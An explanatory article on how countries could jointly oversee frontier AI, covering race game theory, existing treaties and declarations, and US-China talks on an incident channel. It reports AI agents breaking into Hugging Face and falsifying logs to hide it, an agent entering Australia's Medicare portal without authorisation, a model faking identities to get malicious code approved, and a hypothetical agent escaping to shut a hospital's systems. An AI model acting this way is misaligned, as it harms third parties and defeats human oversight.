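# How countries could oversee each other's AI development: shared oversight, pooled resources and mutual accountability

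## Why would countries need to oversee each other's AI development?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do most of that work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and rivals such as Alibaba in China. What they build can help or hurt people in other countries, so governments, researchers and some of the companies have proposed shared oversight, in which several countries jointly examine AI development inside any one of them. Many proposals go further and call for mutual accountability, in which countries would report to each other, examine each other and impose consequences on a country that broke its commitments.

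The obvious thing for an overseer to monitor is compute, the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of what a pause in AI development would need, describes compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. The same chips serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so nobody can tell from the building alone what they are being used for. But data centres are large and stay in one place, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain are concentrated in a small number of countries. A law or treaty can therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above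 which its rules apply. Such a threshold should cover only a few projects.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much harder to keep track of. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Thresholds also become outdated as training gets cheaper. In 2023, Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that only the richest companies can build today may be within reach of many others in a few years.

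### Why one country's law falls short

AI systems had already reinvented dangerous chemicals by 2023, and Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, expected malicious people to use such abilities against targets anywhere in the world. A model that writes good code can also search other people's code for weaknesses, including the code that runs critical infrastructure. Accidents can do harm far from where they start. In July 2026, by OpenAI's own account, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because people can use a model from almost anywhere, national rules may fail to manage the risk even at home, so a country with strict laws and no frontier AI company of its own is still exposed to misuse and accidents.

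A large enough country could instead try to influence AI development abroad through its own laws. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for governing AI, lists this among five broad approaches. The country can restrict exports in the chip supply chain, or it can regulate its own market, leading foreign firms that want to sell there to adopt its rules (the "Brussels effect"). By 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Such export controls can slow a rival down, but they don't show anyone what the rival is doing in its data centres or give it a new reason to be careful.

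A single country can also restrain its own companies, but a competitor abroad may then catch up. In Gan's scenario, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because less knowledge spreads as the gap closes. This gives the leader some room to pause, but not much. A milder rule would cap the monthly risk that the leading country's companies may run. In Gan's results, this lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does, because the cap slows the leader late, when models are most capable, and lets the follower draw level. These numbers rest on assumed inputs, and Gan offers them as illustrations, not estimates, but they show how a sensible domestic law could make the world less safe.

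### A game for two countries

Strategists usually simplify the problem to two countries that can each hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gains a lead and gets 4, while the other gets 1. Only the order of the payoffs matters.

| What the rival does | Holding back pays | Racing pays, first game | Racing pays, second game |
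|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Races | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first game, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 by racing and 1 by holding back if its rival races. Racing is better by one either way, so knowing the rival's plans wouldn't change the country's choice. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses nearly the same numbers to set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The rest of the paper argues against that case.

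Now change one number. Let the lone racer get 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because a hurried programme may go wrong and ruin the racer along with everybody else. If the rival holds back, racing now pays less than holding back too, 2.5 against 3. If the rival races, racing still pays 2 against 1. Mutual restraint has become stable, since neither country gains by breaking it alone. Mutual racing is stable as well, and which of the two happens depends on what each country expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, a coordination game or a trust dilemma. With these payoffs a country does better to hold back if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above two in three. (If that chance is p, holding back is worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 0.5p, and the two are equal when p is 2/3.)

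Verification, the means by which one party gains evidence that another is keeping an agreement, serves a different purpose in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone doesn't prevent racing, because a country that is certain its rival is holding back still does better by racing. But evidence can justify a penalty, which changes the payoffs. In Gan's version of the game, the penalty is that the other country starts racing again, which deters cheating if discovery is likely enough and early enough to spoil the head start. Even then, mutual racing remains a possible outcome.

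In the trust dilemma, verification makes each side more confident that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that it does not change the payoffs and need not be perfect. It only has to raise each side's confidence above a threshold, which falls as mutual racing gets worse. (If mutual racing were worth 1.5 in the second game, any chance above 50% would be enough.) In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. If inspection or some other means lowers the 20% to below 10%, it holds back, even though it fears both outcomes as much as before.

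### Which game describes reality

People who study the race disagree about this, sometimes sharply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, and measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ:

U = m(own) − ψ · m(rival), with ψ greater than zero.

If two countries judge their AI development only by their position relative to each other, either one loses ground as soon as it slows down to make its systems safer. Both will therefore always race and do only the minimum of safety work. But this measure ignores disasters that would harm both countries.

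Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached a similar verdict in 2024 without the algebra. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes his view, quotes him at length. Being months behind might mean being behind permanently, he argued, so "breakout" is too easy and any arms control deal would be unstable. (Breakout is a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability, before others can respond.)

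*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, uses one model to show when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game. Being first to AGI is worth A and being second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the catastrophes that haste makes more likely. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game when c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain is 2, so the race becomes a coordination game once c exceeds 2. The model also shows why fear of catastrophe alone does not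 stop a race. Once one country accelerates, the other cannot avoid the loss by holding back.

The forum post applies much the same test to the chance of losing control. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, restraint becomes stable once that chance passes 10%. If disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, which is closer to what Hunter Ash, another sceptic quoted in the post, thinks an agreement would require.

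These models treat the two countries as identical. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one of them lead and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two equal countries in a winner-takes-all contest that the stronger side is fairly sure to win, its formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each would stop even if the other carried on, and between the two figures lies the trust dilemma. When one country is ahead, the leader may pause because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees its chance and races. An agreement would then have to bind two countries with different incentives. The paper is a preprint. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence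 until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely, so the paper's suggestion that growing alarm is bringing a moratorium closer deserves some caution.

These writers disagree mostly about how large the winner's prize and the shared danger are, which nobody has measured, and about what leaders believe about both. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. Katzke and Futerman accept that it could, but argue that losing control of a machine able to overpower the armies of great powers would be terrible, and that rivals might go to war to stop a country from building one. The second argument seems stronger because it starts from the racers' own assumptions, but it works only on leaders who think loss of control is a real possibility.

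Designers of agreements do not need to know whether countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper about companies, observes that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. It is therefore safe to plan for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder of the two. But this requires closer inspection and real penalties, and Ho and colleagues expect consensus to get harder to reach as monitoring gets more intrusive.

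### Four tasks that proposals run together

"An international agency for AI" can mean very different things, because proposals tend to combine four tasks. Setting standards means agreeing on what a careful developer or a competent regulator does. Verification means checking whether parties follow those standards. Enforcement means acting against a party that breaches them or a country that never joined. Sharing resources means pooling compute and research, or distributing access to models and their benefits. Any of these can exist without the rest. For example, inspectors can report a breach that nobody punishes, and a joint laboratory can do good research without its members learning anything about each other's domestic programmes.

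Two early surveys mapped the proposals. Ho and colleagues sketched four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and spread access to it, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and models for safety research, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. Maas and Villalobos covered 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. By task, the two lists line up roughly like this:

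| Task | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Commission on Frontier AI (the agreed facts); Advanced AI Governance Organization (the rules) | Scientific consensus-building; political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation |
| Verification | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if states let it monitor | No separate model |
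| Enforcement | No separate model | Enforcement of standards or restrictions |
| Sharing resources | Frontier AI Collaborative; AI Safety Project | International joint research; distribution of benefits or access |
| None of the four | | Stabilization and emergency response |

The gaps in the middle of the table matter because of what the two-country game requires. Under "rulemaking and enforcement", Ho and colleagues list setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, but no penalty for a country in breach. They do suggest some pressure on countries that stay out. Members could reserve AI technology or compute for participants, or refuse AI imports from countries without certification, as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization.

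They also described how each body might fail. The commission would have little research to draw on, and governments would try to influence its findings. The technology changes within months, too fast for standards that take years to write. The collaborative could spread dangerous models along with useful ones, and the safety project might draw researchers away from the companies doing the risky work.

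Maas and Villalobos also raise doubts about founding new bodies at all. They warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions, and the United States in particular has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements.

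## What have governments agreed to so far?

Governments have endorsed many texts about AI since 2023, but none of the arrangements in this section gives a country the right to inspect AI development in another. The only treaty among them does not cover defence, national security or most research. The rest are voluntary. Companies answer questionnaires, state-backed institutes jointly try out tests, scientists write reports for the United Nations, and leaders publish appeals. The table lists the most binding arrangement first.

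| Arrangement | Who is bound | What they disclose | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it, once enough have done so | Reports on how they apply it | The other parties, at a joint conference | Negotiation between the countries concerned |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody; companies volunteer | Answers to questions about how they manage risk | Nobody formally; anyone can read the answers | No penalty |
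| Network of AI safety institutes | Nobody; members cooperate by choice | Methods and results of joint tests | The institutes compare results with each other | No penalty |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing | The panel reviews research, not countries | No penalty |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nobody | Serious incidents, if governments act on the call | Independent evaluators and perhaps a new UN institution | Not specified |
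| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by political promise | Known risks of models, non-sensitive test results and serious incidents | Qualified independent experts | Not specified |

### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, began studying the case for an AI treaty in 2019 and started drafting one in 2022. Countries first signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It requires governments to assess the risks and effects of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions based on AI. Signatories include the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, but not China.

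The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, not those that have only signed. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. The United States has not ratified it, so neither of the two leading AI powers is bound by it.

For frontier AI, the convention's exemptions matter more than its list of signatories. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, each country can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That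 exemption would usually cover a company training a new model until its release, although the accidents and thefts that worry other countries can happen before then.

Parties must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. They are to settle disputes over compliance through negotiation or other peaceful means. The conference has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. This is normal for human rights treaties, which mostly work through publicity and domestic courts. That approach may help a person refused a loan by an algorithm, but it doesn't give governments a way to find out what AI systems their rivals are training.

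### Companies report on themselves

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) instead addressed the companies directly. In October 2023, with Japan in the chair, its leaders adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of what they called the Hiroshima process. Italy announced in December 2024, at the end of its own year in the chair, that the G7 had agreed on a way to track whether organisations that had volunteered to follow the code were keeping to it, according to CISAC's *Sommet de Paris 2025 pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a statement by rights-holders.

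The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a questionnaire to ask companies how they identify risks, test their models, protect them from theft and handle incidents, and it publishes the answers. The first answers appeared in April 2025. About twenty organisations took part, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Published answers let customers and regulators compare companies' practices, and a company that described a safeguard it did not have would risk its reputation. But nobody visits to check that the safeguard exists. The governments that designed the scheme also don't report on themselves, so France can't use it to learn what the United States requires of its laboratories. This falls short of mutual accountability, because only companies report, and they do so voluntarily.

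### Institutes that test together

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States created the first two in November 2023. In May 2024, leaders meeting in Seoul agreed to link these institutes in a network that would include those two countries, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Kenya later agreed to join and is the only African member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the British institute as coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes have also dropped from their names.

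Of all the existing arrangements this one comes closest to shared oversight, because officials from several countries actually examine the same models. They have run three joint exercises:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
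- In February 2025 members put more than 6,000 translated prompts to models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts tested for five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and help with violent crime. Both human annotators and another AI model judged the answers.
- In July 2025 members turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity.

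In the second exercise, the strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI judge varied too, so a country that relied on the judge in a language it handled badly could have passed an unsafe model. In the third exercise, members were more interested in how to test agents than in how any particular agent scored.

Common testing methods are a necessary step toward mutual oversight. Suppose two countries agree that neither will release a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, but their institutes test the same model and get different results. Neither government could then prove a breach, and each could accuse the other of rigging the test. Common methods remove one source of conflicting results. But the exercises covered models that the testers could already obtain. They did not include a search for undeclared training, and the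 members accepted no duty to act on the results.

The institutes also differ widely in their resources and legal powers. The British one grew out of a taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years, and the Japanese institute employs about 23 people. Most can test unreleased models only if the companies consent. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because European law lets it demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers.

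In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American member, the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department gave it the job of guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. Its name changed again in October 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It can still run careful tests with British colleagues, but given that job, it seems unlikely to help them write common rules that constrain American companies.

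### The UN's panel and its dialogue

Because every country belongs to the United Nations, its AI bodies have the widest membership of the four standing arrangements, and probably the least power. The General Assembly created two of these bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individual experts and summarise what research shows about AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss policy. Both deal only with civilian AI.

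The panel resembles the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023, and its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. By September 2026 it had issued its first thematic brief. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including people at frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad (*في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Relying on invitations is a weakness in the panel's design because the companies that build the newest models hold much of the evidence about them, and the panel cannot compel anyone to share it.

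Governments held the Dialogue's first session in July 2026. They meet again for an informal plenary on 15 December 2026, and the second session follows in May 2027. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that the Dialogue gives each country a voice and the panel gives all of them the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The shared evidence helps small countries, which could not afford to assess frontier AI by themselves, but neither body can tell them whether another country is behaving carefully.

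### What leaders asked for in September

By the autumn of 2026 some governments wanted more. On 21 September, during the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories said they were acting because capable AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation.

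They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

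Of the four tasks in the previous section, the proposed institution would take on standards and verification but not enforcement. Even this is tentative, because the leaders asked UN members to explore the idea and did not promise to found anything. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency or compulsory testing regime, and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds. Some press accounts made the plan sound firmer. *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, from the Swiss outlet cash.ch, described a body that would set binding standards and carry out inspections itself, but the call's wording is weaker on both points.

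News reports also differ on how many countries signed. The President of the Republic of Finland lists 22 signatories, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and both Finland's president and its prime minister, so the list covers 20 countries and the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counts Singapore, the EU and 19 others, which is the same total. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries, probably because Finland appears twice.

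The 20 signatories were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to others. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed when it came out. Their absence is a serious gap in a call about controlling frontier models, because the signatories could carry out all three requests among themselves and still have almost no frontier development to oversee. Their influence would have to come from their markets and the EU's regulators.

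### What companies promised in Paris

Seven weeks later, France produced its own declaration, and this time companies signed too. President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants on 9 November, many by video. The French presidency published the outcome as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which takes its list from the Canadian prime minister's office, adds four civil society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

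Five of the six governments had already backed the September call, so only the host was new. Other governments attended but did not sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) lists the leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone among the participants, along with the US Treasury Secretary. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said countries might take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

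The signatories made commitments under three headings, which ABC Color sets out in some detail:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for assessing frontier models, using the work of the institutes' network. It will give special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. Signatories will publish results that are not sensitive, in a standard format, in a shared public repository.
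- **Information.** They will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan secure, confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- **Responsibility.** Developers will tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate them, and set up ways to shut them down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

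This is more concrete than the September call, especially the repository. If laboratories and institutes published comparable results in one place, outsiders could see when a company had skipped a test that its competitors ran. But the signatories could label any embarrassing result "sensitive", and ABC Color's account mentions no outside body to review that choice.

The French presidency somewhat overstated the declaration's novelty by presenting it as the first to gather company commitments for a coordinated international response to frontier risks. Companies had already made the Frontier Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the presidency's own text lists them among the new declaration's foundations. Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments but did not sign the declaration in Paris.

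*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak. That criticism seems fair, because a company could find that its model helps an amateur make a biological weapon, report the finding honestly and release the model anyway without breaking any shared limit. Libnanews adds that the Élysée's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. In *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the Canadian technology outlet BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

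The company and government signatures also match up poorly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, but the United States, which is best placed to make those promises legally binding, did not sign. France and Canada can at least regulate Mistral and Cohere, which are based there.

### A framework within a year

In Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), he wanted the framework to include all countries and warned that humanity needs international oversight to keep control of the technology.

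In his speech to the Security Council the next day, he called for common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua. He also wanted companies to be held accountable, arguing that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because societies held the makers to account. He said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

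A Secretary-General can ask for such a framework but has no power to impose one. One year is also an ambitious deadline, since the Council of Europe took five years to get from its first study to a signing ceremony, for a treaty that avoids defence and most research. A one-year framework could be much simpler, perhaps a list of agreed tests and a promise to share the results, and negotiators could start from the Paris commitments. But independent oversight of what happens inside laboratories is the most intrusive item on Guterres's list, so it is the most likely to be dropped from a text that all countries must accept in twelve months. The Dialogue's session in May 2027 will come about halfway through that period.

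### Should governments enforce existing law first?

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim of the September call but told reporters that society is losing control of the companies that make AI rather than of the technology. In remarks reported by cash.ch, he said a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while companies carry on undisturbed. He said the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European legislation and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expected the recklessness to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

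He has a point about speed and power. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. No arrangement in the table carries a comparable penalty. The law also gives Europeans some influence over American developers through the Brussels effect, even though the United States has signed neither autumn declaration. If an AI agent breaks into someone's computers, prosecutors do not need a new UN institution to open a case.

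Supporters of an international agreement reply that these laws don't cover the cases it is meant for. The AI Office has power over providers on the European market, but not over a foreign military programme or a company that never sells in Europe, and it cannot tell China what the United States is doing. American prosecutors can charge an American executive, but a rival abroad may use the resulting delay to catch up. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for supporting the September call, writing that the risks cross borders and so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", The Straits Times reports.

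Governments can do both. By enforcing rules at home, they would learn what makes a safety test or incident report useful, and could show other countries that they hold their own companies to the standards they propose. Some of the Paris promises also need national law to have any effect. The clearest example is the promise to settle who pays for large-scale harm across borders. Once a parliament has written it into law, a victim abroad could sue a developer without waiting for an international agency.

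## How would one country warn another of an AI accident?

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the attackers were probably its own agents, according to the technical report it published in August. It therefore could not have explained the attack until a week after it ended. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

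The Australian government waited much longer to learn of another accident. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions both this breach and a British security test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

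OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so they could deal with the July attack without diplomats. The Medicare breach crossed a border. Incident channels are meant for such cases. They are agreed lines through which governments notify each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. The autumn declarations in New York and Paris called on governments to share incident reports, but neither set up a channel. The United States and China have promised to set one up between them.

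### How the United States and China came to agree

American and Chinese leaders held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. President Xi Jinping seemed serious about wanting a hotline for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two governments arranged further talks in Switzerland in 2024. But four people who attended the Swiss talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, later said that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

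Xi and President Joe Biden still reached an understanding in Peru that November. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The White House's statement at the time committed the two leaders only to keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. That wording would still allow AI to help detect a missile launch or advise a commander. The understanding also gave neither side a way to check on the other.

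Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but found it uninterested. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

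Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both men's leaders listen to them, which helps, but the two mainly deal with each other on tariffs.

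Xi visited Washington later that month, and each government published an account of what the leaders had agreed. The accounts match almost sentence for sentence, but the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. The difference is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing. If American officials later reserved "super intelligence" for the most powerful models, the two governments would have promised to report different accidents.

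A more serious weakness is that both texts commit the two countries to establishing a channel but don't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other. Stan reports that before the summit, American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats.

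### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

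Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report from that day, predicted that the two sides would settle the details of the channel within days. Bessent reported a different result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is hard to know exactly what China accepted.

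It is also unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but neither seems to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An accident at a hospital, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes onto the internet and shuts down a Chengdu hospital's computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA a similar example of what the channel would be for. Several steps have to succeed before a useful warning reaches the hospital.

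Before one country can warn another, the company that had the accident must tell its own government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), argue that the channel would fail at this step today because neither country's companies supply the information it would need. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The White House accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September sets no deadlines and does not require the companies to notify regulators.

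Some US states have gone further. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A developer might therefore alert a California official within a day without the federal government knowing about the incident.

If the agent were Chinese and the hospital in Ohio, the weak point would be different. Beijing can order a company to talk, but Lee and Hedlin note that several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and that China has no central body for testing it. Many of its best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand to see a company's internal logs. (The American testing centre has a budget of only $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart.) And if someone had built the agent on a model with published weights,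 the model's developer might not know that anything had happened.

Someone must then decide whether the accident is serious enough to report. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. A hospital shutdown would clearly qualify. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested a lower threshold to VOA: an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would let countries warn each other before anyone gets hurt, but it could also produce so many trivial warnings that important ones are missed. An agent that nobody can stop probably warrants a call, however little damage it has done so far.

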